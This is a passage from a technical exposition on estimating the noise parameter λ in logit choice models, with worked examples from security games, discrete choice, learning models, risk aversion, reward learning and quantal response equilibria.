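The delta-method interval excludes temperatures above 1.81, even though a temperature of 5 fits these ten choices tolerably well. The likelihood-ratio interval doesn't have this problem, because expressing the parameter on a different scale doesn't change the likelihood. Its endpoints can be converted just as easily to the probability that the agent takes the best of the three actions, which is easier to picture. On that scale, the interval runs from 40% to 89%.

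The exact interval in the last row can be computed because the log-likelihood depends on the choices only through their total, 16 points. It contains every λ for which totals of 16 or more and totals of 16 or less each have a probability of at least 2.5%. It is somewhat conservative because the total can take only 21 values. In larger samples the choice of method matters little. With a thousand decisions in the same proportions, the delta method gives temperatures from 0.86 to 1.03, and inverting the Wald interval for λ gives 0.86 to 1.04.

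The observer may also want to know whether the agent did better than chance. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives 2.13, with a two-sided p-value of 3.3%. The likelihood-ratio test compares the maximized log-likelihood of −8.07 with the value of −10.99 at λ = 0 and gives a p-value of 1.6%. This example is small enough to check by counting. Of the 59,049 equally likely sequences of ten random choices, 891 (1.5%) earn 16 points or more, and doubling that for a two-sided test gives 3.0%.

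### Which decisions are informative

If two actions differ in value by d and the agent takes the better one with probability p, the decision contributes d²p(1 − p) to the information. This contribution is zero when the actions tie and close to zero when d is very small or very large, so the most informative decisions have an intermediate d.

Since p depends only on the product λd, we can write the information per choice as (λd)²p(1 − p)/λ² and find the λd that maximizes it for a given λ. Setting the derivative to zero gives λd(2p − 1) = 2, so λd ≈ 2.40. At this value, the agent takes the better action about 92% of the time and each choice provides information of 0.439/λ². The relative standard error after n such choices is therefore 1/√(0.439n), and reducing it to 10% requires about 228 choices.

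| λd | Better action taken | Information, relative to the best gap | Choices for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.6% | 40,100 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 13% | 1,702 |
| 1 | 73% | 45% | 509 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 100% | 228 |
| 4 | 98% | 64% | 354 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 20% | 1,126 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1% | 22,028 |

The low figures for large gaps also limit what choices can show about a large λ. *The Importance of Constraint Smoothness for Parameter Estimation in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (2018) observes that in two-option learning tasks with values between 0 and 1, raising λ above about 10 has little visible effect on choices. The point at which λ stops mattering depends on the gap between the values. The observation holds when the options are worth 0.99 and 0.01, but when they are worth 0.51 and 0.49, an agent with λ = 10 takes the better one 55% of the time and an agent with λ =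 100 takes it 88% of the time.

Having more actions can make each choice much more informative. With one good action and nine equally bad ones, the most informative gap is λd ≈ 3.5, where the agent takes the good action 79% of the time. Each choice is almost five times as informative as the best choice between two actions, and 49 choices are enough for a 10% relative error. A random chooser would find the good action only one time in ten, so finding it often is strong evidence of precision. This works only if the agent treats the nine bad actions as separate options.

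The relative-error figures are large-sample results, and a short experiment should use smaller gaps. With ten two-action decisions at the gap that is ideal for large samples, the agent has a 42% chance of making no mistakes, in which case no finite estimate exists. At λd = 1, that chance is 4%.

### Choosing the decisions in advance

The best gap is 2.40/λ, so an experimenter needs a rough estimate of λ before designing the experiment. A moderate error in this estimate is tolerable. If the true λ is twice the estimate, each choice provides 42% of the maximum information, and if it is half the estimate, each choice provides 58%. The experimenter can start with a range of gaps, estimate λ from the first few dozen choices, and then concentrate on gaps near 2.40/λ̂.

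The best design changes if the agent also has an unknown fixed leaning towards the option on the left, which adds a constant to its log-odds. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) gives the D-optimal design for the equivalent statistical model, a logistic regression with an unknown intercept and slope. This design makes the joint confidence region for the two parameters as small as possible. With λ = 1 and no actual leaning, the left option should be better by 1.54 in half of the decisions, and the right option better by 1.54 in the other half. The agent then takes the better option 82% of the time. For λ = 2 the gaps halve to 0.77. Designs that have to work for a range of parameter values generally need more than two different gaps.

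When the options have several attributes, an experimenter can adjust one of them, such as the price, until people choose each option with the desired frequency. Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, derives designs for the conditional logit that work this way.

A Bayesian experimenter averages over a prior instead of relying on one guess, and picks the task expected to reduce uncertainty the most. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a planning task in which an agent pays to reveal hidden rewards on a branching tree before choosing a path. The agent chooses by the logit rule, but the parameters inferred are how many steps ahead it plans and how many revealed rewards it remembers, not λ. No single tree was best for all the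 paper's purposes.

*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) studies an observer who also plays the game. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to an action and the follower responds after seeing it. Here the observer is the leader, who wants to learn the follower's costs. After each round, the leader re-estimates them by maximum likelihood and then takes the action with the highest Fisher information at the current estimate.

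The leader knows λ throughout, and λ equals 1 in the simulations. The unknowns are three numbers in the follower's cost function, so the information is a matrix. Chen and colleagues score this matrix by its trace, its determinant or its smallest eigenvalue. (They call the first A-optimality, but that name usually refers to minimising the trace of the inverse matrix.) In 50 runs of 20 rounds, choosing the leader's actions by any of the three scores gave estimates with less variance than choosing them at random.

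The leader's most informative action may be a bad move in the game, so a second algorithm minimises the leader's expected cost minus a weight times the information. The weight shrinks to zero over time. In simulations, a leader using this algorithm approached the equilibrium faster than one that never explored.

Choosing actions this way would not help a leader that already knew the costs and wanted to learn λ in the simulated game. The follower's cost is quadratic there, so its action is normally distributed around its best response. If the action has h dimensions, the variance of the cost is h/(2λ²). The leader's action changes the best response but not this variance, so every action is equally informative about λ. With two dimensions, as in the simulations, reducing the relative error to 10% takes 100 rounds.

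### A security game with eight gates

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013, *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*) used maximum likelihood to estimate λ for human attackers and then tested the result on new people. Their online game imitates security at the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. As in the gate game of Roth and colleagues, the player attacks one of eight gates, and the value of a gate is its expected payoff. Guards protect three of the gates, and the screen shows each gate's reward, penalty and probability of being guarded.

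Yang and colleagues recruited 80 subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each played the same 35 games, which combined seven sets of rewards and penalties with five ways of allocating the guards. The researchers prove that the log-likelihood is concave by writing its second derivative as a sum over pairs of gates, much as the Albatross proof does. The printed formula for each game omits a factor of N, the number of subjects who played it. The omission does not affect the second derivative's sign, but a standard error computed from the formula would be about nine times too large, since √80 ≈ 8.9.

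Gradient descent gave λ̂ = 0.55 per point. The same method had given 0.76 on data from an earlier study by James Pita and colleagues. When one of two gates is worth two points more, an attacker picks it 75% of the time if λ = 0.55 and 82% of the time if λ = 0.76.

Yang and colleagues give no standard error, but their published payoffs and guard allocations allow a rough estimate. At λ = 0.55, the variance of the gate values averages about 1 per choice in two of the seven payoff sets. If the other five are similar, the 2,800 choices give a Fisher information of about 2,800 and a standard error of about 0.02. Differences between subjects could make the standard error up to √35 ≈ 6 times as large, or 0.11. Sampling error in the new data cannot explain the gap between 0.55 and 0.76 if the standard error is 0.02, but it might if the standard error is 0.11.

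About a fifth of the games contributed almost nothing to the estimate. These used DOBSS, an algorithm that assumes the attacker always picks the best gate and therefore tends to allocate guards so that the gates are equally attractive. In one payoff set, all eight gates were worth between 1.60 and 1.71 points, and the variance was about 0.001, compared with 1.8 under the most informative of the other allocations. When new subjects later played this game, 36% attacked the gate with the fewest guards, though the logit rule with λ = 0.55 gives every gate a probability of 12% or 13%. Something besides expected payoff attracted them to that gate, and Yang and colleagues also fitted a model with a second parameter to account for this.

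They then computed the best guard allocation against an attacker with each value of λ. The defender's payoff can have several local peaks as a function of the allocation, so they repeated the search from 300 random starting points. New subjects played against both allocations, and against eight others, in all seven payoff sets. The published choices imply these average payoffs for the defender:

| Guard allocation | Average payoff to the defender |
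|---|---|
| DOBSS (perfectly rational attacker) | −1.23 |
| COBRA (attacker picks any gate close enough to the best) | −0.64 |
| Logit attacker, λ = 0.55 | −0.15 |
| Logit attacker, λ = 0.76 | −0.14 |

COBRA had been the best-performing strategy in earlier experiments with people. Both logit allocations beat it significantly in five of the seven payoff sets and beat DOBSS in six. The two logit allocations performed about equally well. The one for 0.55 did better in four payoff sets, the one for 0.76 did better in two, and there was practically no difference in the seventh. The two values also gave about equally accurate predictions of how often people would attack each gate.

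The two estimates differ by more than a third, but the probability that any given gate has a guard differs by at most four percentage points between the two allocations. A more precise estimate of λ would have helped this defender very little, while treating the attackers as perfectly rational lowered the defender's payoff by more than a point per attack.

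## Estimating the noise when the agent's payoffs are partly unknown

In the security game every gate had a known expected payoff, so λ was the only unknown. Often an observer knows each option's attributes but not how much the agent cares about each one. In the conditional logit, the value of option a is then a weighted sum w·x(a) of its attributes, and, as in the example of fares and travel times, the observer can estimate only the product θ = λw from choices. Doubling λ and halving every weight leaves every choice probability unchanged, so no number of choices can separate λ from w.

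The log-likelihood is concave in θ but not in λ and w together. Suppose there is one attribute and the best-fitting value of λw is 4. Then λ = 1 with w = 4 and λ = 4 with w = 1 both maximize the log-likelihood. Halfway between them, λ and w are both 2.5, so their product is 6.25 and the fit is worse. A concave function cannot dip between two of its maxima. Every point on the curve λw = 4 fits equally well, so neither parameter has a finite standard error. A program that searches over both parameters will stop at a point on the curve that depends on where it started. If it starts with both parameters at zero, it will not move, because both partial derivatives are zero there.

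### Fixing the scale

The observer has to add information, commonly in one of three ways. The usual convention is to set λ = 1 and treat θ as the weights. *logitr* (2022), which describes a package for fitting logit models, calls this "preference space". The weights are then relative to the size of the noise, so a fare weight of −0.5 means each extra dollar of fare lowers the log-odds of choosing a route by 0.5.

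Alternatively, the observer can set one weight to a known value, usually −1 per dollar of price. The other weights are then amounts of money, and λ is again unknown, equal to the size of the price weight in θ. *logitr* calls this "willingness-to-pay space". Both versions describe the same model and reach the same maximum, so it is easiest to estimate θ, in which the log-likelihood is concave, and then divide by the size of the price weight. Searching directly over λ and the dollar amounts loses concavity, because these parameters multiply each other. The division is unreliable if people barely respond to price, because the price weight is then close to zero.

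The remaining option is to calibrate λ on choices whose values the observer knows, then use that λ for the choices with unknown weights. This assumes that the agent is equally precise in both tasks, and the observer cannot check this from the second task alone. If the agent is half as precise in the second task, the estimated weights will all be half their true size, though their ratios will still be right.

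### Unknown weights in the security games

The second model of Yang and colleagues gives the gate with the fewest guards a bonus, to account for its unexplained popularity. The probability of attacking gate i is proportional to

exp(λᵤuᵢ + λₛSᵢ),

where uᵢ is the gate's expected payoff and Sᵢ is 1 for the least guarded gate and 0 for the others. This is a conditional logit with two attributes, and the log-likelihood is concave in λᵤ and λₛ together. The estimates were 0.6 and 0.77. Since the payoff is already in points, λᵤ is an ordinary rationality parameter, slightly higher than the 0.55 of the plain model because the bonus now explains some of what had looked like noise. Being the least guarded gate is worth 0.77/0.6 = 1.3 points to an attacker.

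In the game where 36% of subjects attacked the least guarded of eight almost equally valuable gates, the fitted bonus raises the predicted share to between 22% and 25%. This closes about half the gap between the plain model's prediction and the observed share.

Adding the bonus made little difference to the defender's results in the original seven payoff sets. Yang and colleagues therefore picked four new sets in which the two models gave clearly different guard allocations, and had 80 subjects play them. In two of these sets, the plain model's allocation put the fewest guards at a gate where the defender would lose at least 6 points if an attack succeeded, and more than 10% of the subjects attacked that gate. Nobody attacked it under the allocation from the model with the bonus, and that allocation did significantly better. In the other two sets, the defender would lose only 1 point at the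 least-guarded gate, and the allocations performed about equally well.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replaced expected payoff with a weighted sum. In their model, subjective-utility quantal response, the value of a gate is w₁ times the probability of a guard, plus w₂ times the reward, plus w₃ times the penalty. They set λ = 1 "without loss of generality", which is correct here because all three weights are free. They estimated weights of −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15 from 33 people who each played 10 games.

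The λ of 1 in this model is a convention, so comparing it with 0.55 or 0.76 would be a mistake. What we can compare is how strongly each model makes the attacker respond to a change. Take a gate with a reward of 5, a penalty of −5 and a guard three times in eight, the average when three guards protect eight gates. The table shows how the log-odds of an attack on it change:

| Change in the gate | Expected payoff with λ = 0.76 | Fitted weights |
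|---|---|---|
| guard 10 percentage points more likely | −0.76 | −0.99 |
| reward 1 point higher | +0.48 | +0.37 |
| penalty 1 point milder | +0.29 | +0.15 |

The people in these games reacted more to guards and less to the amounts at stake than an attacker who weights each payoff by its probability would.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested the predictions on 100 other payoff sets. A chi-squared test at the 5% level found no significant misfit in 51% of them for the three weights, 44% for a version that added the defender's reward and penalty, and 8% for the plain logit rule. The plain rule was at a disadvantage because its λ of 0.76 came from an older experiment, but a better λ would probably not have been enough. In an earlier comparison, guard allocations based on the plain rule lost to MATCH, an algorithm that limits the defender's losses without modelling the attacker's noise, even after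 the researchers re-estimated λ. With the three fitted weights, the logit allocation beat MATCH significantly in 13 of 22 payoff sets and lost in one.

The weights did not keep their signs in later work. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, describe experiments in which the fitted weight on guard coverage was positive every time, as if people were attracted to guards. In fact they avoided heavily guarded targets and attacked those with moderate to very low coverage, a pattern that a straight line in coverage fits badly. The remedy was to replace the coverage probability p by

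f(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ),

with δ and γ unknown. For any fixed δ and γ the log-likelihood is still concave in the weights, but it need not be concave in all the parameters at once.

### Comparing the weights of two groups

Suppose travellers in one city have fitted weights of −0.5 per dollar and −0.1 per minute, and those in another have −0.25 and −0.05. Both groups value time at $0.20 per minute. The smaller weights don't show that people in the second city care half as much about money and time, because they may simply choose more noisily, or the planner may know less about what influences them. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, warned marketing researchers that weights from two data sets will differ in size whenever the error variances do, even if preferences are identical.

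Their test uses a relative scale μ. The observer fits each data set separately, then fits both together with one set of weights, multiplied by μ in the second data set. With K weights, the separate fits have 2K free parameters and the joint fit has K + 1. If the data sets differ only in scale, twice the loss in log-likelihood from fitting them jointly approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. If the test does not reject that hypothesis, the observer can then test whether μ = 1, meaning that the two data sets are equally noisy. With more than two data sets, the observer sets one scale to 1 and estimates the rest (*Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?*).

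Ohdoko (2008), in *Comparison of Complete Combinatorial and Likelihood Ratio Test*, applied the test to choices between flats around Kobe and Yokohama that differed in size, age, distance from the station, air pollution, orientation and price. Fitting the cities separately gave log-likelihoods of −307.37 and −1,002.04, and fitting them jointly with a relative scale gave −1,367.88. Twice the drop in log-likelihood from the separate fits to the joint fit is 116.94, while the 5% critical value is 11.1 with one weight for each of the six attributes. A difference in noise alone therefore cannot account for the difference between the cities.

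Rejecting equal weights does not show which weights differ. Ohdoko also compared how much people in each city would pay for cleaner air and found no significant difference. This amount is a ratio of two weights, so the scale cancels. It is the relevant comparison for a planner who wants to use Kobe's figure in Yokohama. After a rejection, μ is also hard to interpret as a difference in precision, because no single factor converts one city's weights into the other's.

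The problem returns when individuals within a group differ. According to *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, some researchers argue that much of the apparent variation in tastes is variation in scale, with all of a person's weights larger or smaller together. The paper proposes a model that allows for both. But each person's choices depend only on their own product θ, so the data can at best show how θ varies across people. Any split between taste and noise depends on the shapes assumed for the two distributions. Davis, Burton and Kragt cite a similar warning from Stephane Hess and John Rose, who found that even models that include both may fail to separate them.

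### Learning rates

When an agent learns from experience, its values change over time, so the observer cannot look them up. In the simplest learning model, each option starts with a value of V = 0. After the agent takes an option and receives a reward r, it updates that option's value to V + α(r − V), where the learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. It chooses by the logit rule, using the current values. The observer sees the choices and rewards and wants to estimate both α and λ.

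After a single reward the score λV is λαr, so the first choices depend only on the product λα. The two parameters separate later, because a fast learner's values level off sooner. Suppose an agent repeatedly receives a reward of 1 from one slot machine, and after each reward makes a test choice, without feedback, between that machine and another whose value is still 0. Two agents with the same λα choose the rewarded machine with these probabilities:

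| Rewards so far | α = 0.1, λ = 5 | α = 0.2, λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 72% | 71% |
| 5 | 89% | 84% |
| 10 | 96% | 90% |
| 20 | 99% | 92% |

In a short experiment the log-likelihood therefore has a long, nearly level ridge along which λα is constant. For the first agent, after five test choices, the standard error of λ calculated from the Fisher information is 15 times what it would be if the observer knew α. This ratio falls to 7 after ten choices and 3.4 after twenty.

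The log-likelihood is also flat along λ = 0, where the agent chooses at random whatever its learning rate α, and along α = 0, where it never learns and so chooses at random whatever its λ. Near the point where both are zero, the log-likelihood is approximately a constant plus a multiple of λα. This function has a saddle, curving upwards in one direction and downwards in another, so the log-likelihood isn't concave.

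Treating the parameters separately simplifies the search, though it does not remove the ridge. For any fixed α, the observer can calculate every V from the recorded rewards, and the log-likelihood is then concave in λ. It is enough to try a hundred values of α, find the best λ for each, and plot the maximum log-likelihood against α. A nearly flat plot means that the data cannot separate the two parameters.

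Researchers usually check for such problems with parameter recovery. They simulate an agent with known parameters, fit the model to its choices, and see whether the estimates are close to the true values. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) includes recovery simulations in its workflow for a two-armed bandit, a task in which people learn which of two actions is more rewarding. Its noise parameter is the probability that the observed action differs from the one the agent decided on. Since the agent always decides on the option with the highest value, multiplying all the values by a positive constant doesn't change its decision, so noise cannot be confused with scale. However, the model also treats a serious error as no less likely than a trivial one.

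### Linearising the scores

Reverdy and Leonard deal with curved scores by replacing them with straight lines. Let s(a; ψ) be the score of action a before multiplication by λ, where ψ stands for the unknown learning parameters. The observer picks a guess ψ̄ and writes ψ = ψ̄ + Δ. For small Δ,

λs(a; ψ) ≈ λs(a; ψ̄) + λΔ·∇s(a; ψ̄).

The score and its derivatives at the guess are known numbers, so this is a conditional logit with weights λ and λΔ. The log-likelihood is concave in these weights, and dividing the estimated λΔ by the estimated λ gives the estimated correction to the guess, Δ.

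One application of the method is a model of people searching a grid of 100 squares for high rewards. The agent starts with an uncertain belief about the average reward. Each square's score is its estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, and the temperature falls over time as ν/log t. In one recovery test, the simulated agent's initial belief had a mean of 200 and a variance of 1. The estimation started from a guess of 150 for the mean and 2 for the variance, or from 250 and 0.5. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true values after 30 choices, and the estimates converged to those values within 100.

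A test with a different agent failed because the agent's choices contained too little information. The agent was so uncertain at the start that it spent most of its first 100 choices exploring almost at random. The confidence intervals for two of the three weights were many orders of magnitude wider than the weights, and the estimate of the third stayed biased. A better guess would not have helped, because the guess was already close to the truth.

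The same thing happened when Reverdy and Leonard fitted the model to 326 people, grouped by performance and by which of two reward landscapes they searched. For high performers, the estimates of 1/ν were 0.039 and 0.034 in the two landscapes, each with a standard error of about 0.001. For low performers, they were 0.36 and 0.25, with standard errors of 90 and 1.3. Reverdy and Leonard conclude that high performers have noisier choices and explore more, but the standard errors for low performers are too large to rule out that both groups had the same noise.

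Each guess gives a linearised problem with a single peak, but the original log-likelihood may have several peaks, and a poor guess can lead to the wrong one. Reverdy and Leonard recommend fitting from two different guesses and, if the answers disagree, keeping the one with the higher likelihood. Computing that likelihood from the original scores is safest. The observer can also linearise again at the new estimate and repeat until the estimate stops changing. The slope of the original log-likelihood is then zero, although the peak may still be a local one.

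### Risk aversion

Economists often estimate λ together with a person's aversion to risk. A common utility function for receiving c dollars is c^(1−ω)/(1 − ω), or log c when ω = 1. At ω = 0 the person cares only about the average payoff, and a larger ω means more aversion to risk. We would expect the probability of choosing a risky gamble over a safe one to fall steadily as ω rises.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that it does not. In their example, a gamble pays 60 dollars with probability 10% and 1 dollar otherwise, and the alternative is 5 dollars for certain. A person without noise takes the gamble if ω is below about 0.19. With logit noise and λ = 1, the formula gives:

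| ω | Utility of the gamble minus utility of 5 dollars | Probability of taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 87% |
| 0.5 | −1.12 | 25% |
| 0.75 | −1.27 | 22% |
| 1 | −1.20 | 23% |
| 2 | −0.70 | 33% |
| 5 | −0.22 | 44% |
| 10 | −0.10 | 48% |

The probability falls until ω reaches about 0.75, then rises back towards one half. A very risk-averse person certainly prefers the 5 dollars, but a large ω also shrinks the differences between utilities, and under the logit rule, two options with nearly equal utilities are chosen with nearly equal probability.

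Two values of ω can therefore explain the same behaviour. A person who takes the gamble a third of the time could have ω = 0.32 or ω = 2. The estimates also have a ceiling. If someone always takes the 5 dollars and the observer has fixed λ at 1, the best-fitting ω is 0.75, however risk-averse the person is. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the reversal occurs for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier than the other, with any independent and identically distributed errors, for this utility function and another standard one. Larger payoffs make the problem worse because the turning point moves down towards the value of ω at which a noiseless person would be indifferent.

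Estimating λ as well removes the ceiling but creates another ridge in the likelihood. In the example, ω = 2 with λ = 1 gives the same probability as ω = 10 with λ = 7, so we need choices between other gambles to tell the two pairs apart. Utility is in dollars to the power 1 − ω, so the unit of λ changes with ω, and we can't use λ to rank two people whose risk aversion differs.

The remedy that Apesteguia and Ballester propose is to put the noise into ω itself. Let ω* be the value at which a person would be indifferent between the two options. If the person's momentary risk aversion is ω plus a logistic error, the probability of taking the riskier option is

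1/(1 + exp(−λ(ω* − ω))).

The probability of choosing the riskier option always falls as ω rises. The observer can calculate ω* for each pair of options, so the log-odds are linear in λ and λω, and for such pairs the log-likelihood is concave in both. But λ now measures how stable the person's attitude to risk is rather than how closely the choices follow the best option. The model also gives zero probability to choosing an option that is worse at every level of risk aversion, so one careless click can make the likelihood zero.

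In data on 253 people from an earlier experiment, the estimate of ω was 0.66 with noise in the utilities and 0.75 with noise in ω. Among the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The gap widens where the theory predicts, but it does not show on its own which model is right, because the participants' true risk aversion is unknown. The same reversal can affect estimates of impatience, but it seems to matter less there in practice. The two methods gave discount rates of 0.27 and 0.26 for the same participants.

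### Inferring what a person wants from feedback

Reward learning aims mainly to estimate the unknown payoffs, so the noise is a nuisance parameter. A robot watches a person's demonstrations or asks which of two behaviours they prefer, and tries to infer what the person values. Researchers often fixed λ at 1 or another convenient number. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, asked whether this does harm.

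One study calibrated λ on choices with known values. In grid worlds, a simulated person gave feedback five times for each of four known reward functions, and the robot estimated λ from these 20 responses by maximum likelihood. The robot then used five more responses to infer an unknown reward function from 1,000 candidates. When the simulated person was very noisy, the robot with the fitted λ chose much better behaviour than one that assumed λ = 1, and did about as well as one that knew the true λ.

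Assuming too high a λ did more damage than assuming too low a one. For example, a robot considers it equally likely that a person values option A one point more than option B and that the person doesn't care. The person does value A more, and picks it in eight choices out of ten. The fitted λ is 1.39, which leads the robot to assign the truth a probability of 87%. If the robot assumes λ = 0.5, that probability is still 77%. If it assumes λ = 5, the probability is only 4%, because a person with that λ who preferred A would almost never pick B twice in ten choices.

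Ghosal and colleagues prove this more generally. If the person's choice is worse than the best one by d, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−λd), which shrinks quickly as the assumed λ grows. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward has the highest likelihood under any λ. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise underestimating λ rather than overestimating it when no good estimate is available. An underestimate can still limit what the robot learns, and a robot that assumes λ = 0 learns nothing.

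The wrong λ matters in these cases because the list of candidate rewards fixes their scale. If the robot also considered every multiple of every reward equally plausible, it could offset a doubled λ by halving the reward, and its view of which behaviour is best would not change.

The assumed λ also affects which type of feedback the robot should request. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when the person was precise, but less informative when the person was very noisy. A robot that overestimates λ may therefore keep requesting demonstrations from someone who gives poor ones. Fitting λ helped even when the simulated errors were systematic biases rather than logit noise. The calibration requires tasks with known rewards. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they chose it for simplicity, and suggest that in practice one could estimate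 λ while averaging over the possible rewards.

*Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026), which studies preferences over risky outcomes, simulates pairwise choices and estimates the utilities of the outcomes together with the scale of the noise. This requires fixing the utility scale separately, for instance by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. When the noise scale was estimated, the errors in the estimated utilities shrank towards zero as the number of questions grew. When it was fixed at a wrong value, the size of the errors depended heavily on that value. Setting λ = 1 does not restrict the security-game model with three free weights, but once the utilities have a fixed range, it is an assumption about the agent that may be false.

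## When the action values depend on the noise itself

The proof that the log-likelihood is concave assumes that the value of every action stays fixed as λ varies. This assumption suits an attacker who faces a published guard schedule, but not an agent who allows for an opponent's errors or its own later ones. An action's value then depends on how noisy the agents are, so it is a function u(a; λ), and the score λu(a; λ) is no longer linear in λ. The curvature terms in the general Hessian don't vanish, and they can outweigh the variance.

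### Players who expect each other's mistakes

In 1995 the economist Jack Ochs published an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly played this game. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| D | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. The row player must choose U half the time, because otherwise the column player would always choose L or always choose R. By the same reasoning, the column player must choose L one-fifth of the time. The 4 in the top left corner therefore affects only the column player's probabilities in equilibrium. But real row players respond to it, and chose U more than half the time in the first 48 periods.

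McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, explain this with players who make errors and expect errors from others. Write π for the choice probabilities of all the players and uᵢ(a; π) for the expected payoff of player i's action a when the others follow π. A logit quantal response equilibrium at λ is a π that satisfies

πᵢ(a) = exp(λuᵢ(a; π)) / Σ exp(λuᵢ(b; π))

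for every player and action. The probabilities appear on both sides, so π is a fixed point: if everyone expects π and responds noisily to it, the result is π again. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists, and that as λ grows without limit the equilibria can only converge to Nash equilibria.

They converted Ochs's payoffs to 1982 cents. The two players had different exchange rates, so the row player's 4 points and the column player's 1 point were both worth 1.114 cents. With p for the probability of U and q for that of L, the equilibrium conditions are

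log(p/(1 − p)) = 0.2785λ(5q − 1) and log(q/(1 − q)) = 1.1141λ(1 − 2p).

The solutions at λ = 1, 2 and 3 come from Gambit's *Quantal response equilibria*, part of the documentation for a game theory package:

| λ per cent | U | L | Advantage of U over D (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 58.7% | 45.2% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 61.8% | 37.2% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 61.7% | 31.4% | 0.16 |
| infinite | 50% | 20% | 0 |

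The advantage of U shrinks as λ grows because a more precise column player chooses L less often. The probability that the row player chooses U therefore rises at first and then falls back to one half, which is impossible under a logit rule with two actions and fixed values.

### Several peaks and several branches

The log-likelihood is a concave function of the choice probabilities and peaks at the observed frequencies. The equilibrium model allows only the probabilities that lie on a curve, and the estimate is the point on that curve where the log-likelihood is highest. Along a straight line the log-likelihood would have only one peak, but it can have two along a curve that bends around the data.

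This happens in the last four periods of Ochs's experiment, when people chose U 45.5% of the time and L 28.5% of the time. As λ grows, the equilibrium curve starts at 50% for both, reaches 62% for U, and ends at 50% for U and 20% for L. The data lie between the curve's two ends. The log-likelihood per play of the game falls from −1.386 at λ = 0 to −1.389 near λ = 0.34, then rises towards −1.311 as λ grows. Both ends are local maxima, and a search that starts at λ = 0.1 climbs to λ = 0, the lower of the two.

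The higher peak is at the Nash equilibrium, where λ̂ is infinite. An infinite estimate doesn't imply a perfect record here, because all four actions have positive probability in this equilibrium and the likelihood can stay well below 1 even as λ goes to infinity.

The strength of the evidence for the Nash equilibrium over, say, λ = 3.3 depends on the number of plays. Gambit's documentation gives 128 plays for the first sixteen periods and notes that McKelvey and Palfrey's published log-likelihoods are exactly ten times larger than its own. At the same rate of eight plays per period, the last four periods contain 32 plays, and the log-likelihood at λ = 3.3 is 0.9 below its value in the Nash limit, well within the usual cutoff of 1.92. With ten times as many plays, the gap would be 8.9. The number of plays doesn't affect λ̂, but it changes every standard error and test.

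Games with several Nash equilibria add a further complication, because the solutions may form more than one curve. Consider two hunters who each choose stag or hare. Hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and stag is worth 4 if both choose it and 0 otherwise. If both choose stag with probability p, the equilibrium condition is

log(p/(1 − p)) = λ(4p − 3).

At λ = 0 both hunters choose at random. Stag is then worth 2 on average, less than hare, so p falls towards zero as λ increases. McKelvey and Palfrey call the curve that starts at uniform random choice the principal branch. Once λ exceeds 3.59, there are two more solutions, both with p above 75%. They form a second branch and meet at λ = 3.59. As λ increases, one approaches the equilibrium in which both always hunt stag, and the other approaches a mixed equilibrium with p = 75%.

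Suppose the hunters choose stag 90% of the time. On the principal branch, the best fit is λ = 0, or random choice. On the second branch, λ = 3.66 reproduces the 90% exactly. Bland's chapter *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium* uses this type of game to warn that starting from random choice will miss some solutions.

When there are several branches, one λ can give the same data several different probabilities, so the log-likelihood is not a function of λ. Bland (2026), in *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation*, uses a game called Asymmetric Chicken, which has three equilibria at λ = 1.5, where the row player chooses Up with probability 18%, 93% or 99%. Bland fitted hypothetical data in which the row player chose Up in 25 of 100 decisions and the column player chose Left in 90 of 100, using four random searches with different starting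 points. Three settled near λ = 0.43. The fourth stayed on the other branch, at an average λ of 3.17, where the log posterior density was about 140 lower. A sampler in which the searches share steps brought all four to the correct branch.

### Tracing the branches

Guessing the probabilities, computing everyone's logit response, and repeating doesn't always converge to an equilibrium. In Ochs's game it converges at λ = 2 but not at λ = 3, where each round of responses overshoots by more than the one before. The notebook *Doing statistical game theory* calls iteration at separate values of λ wrong and recommends following the curve of solutions instead.

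A predictor–corrector method is more reliable. It starts from a known solution, usually random choice at λ = 0, and works along the curve:

1. Use the derivatives of the equilibrium conditions to find the direction of the curve, and take a short step that way.
2. Correct the new point with Newton's method until it satisfies the conditions.
3. Lengthen the next step if the correction was quick, and shorten it if the correction was slow or failed.
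4. Compute the slope of the log-likelihood along the curve, and home in on a maximum wherever the slope changes from positive to negative.

The last step takes almost no extra computation, because the first step already computes the curve's direction. The method measures its steps along the curve rather than in λ, so it can follow a branch around a turning point. If the Nash equilibria are known, the observer can find branches other than the principal one by starting close to a Nash equilibrium with a very large λ. Computing all the Nash equilibria can be hard in a large game.

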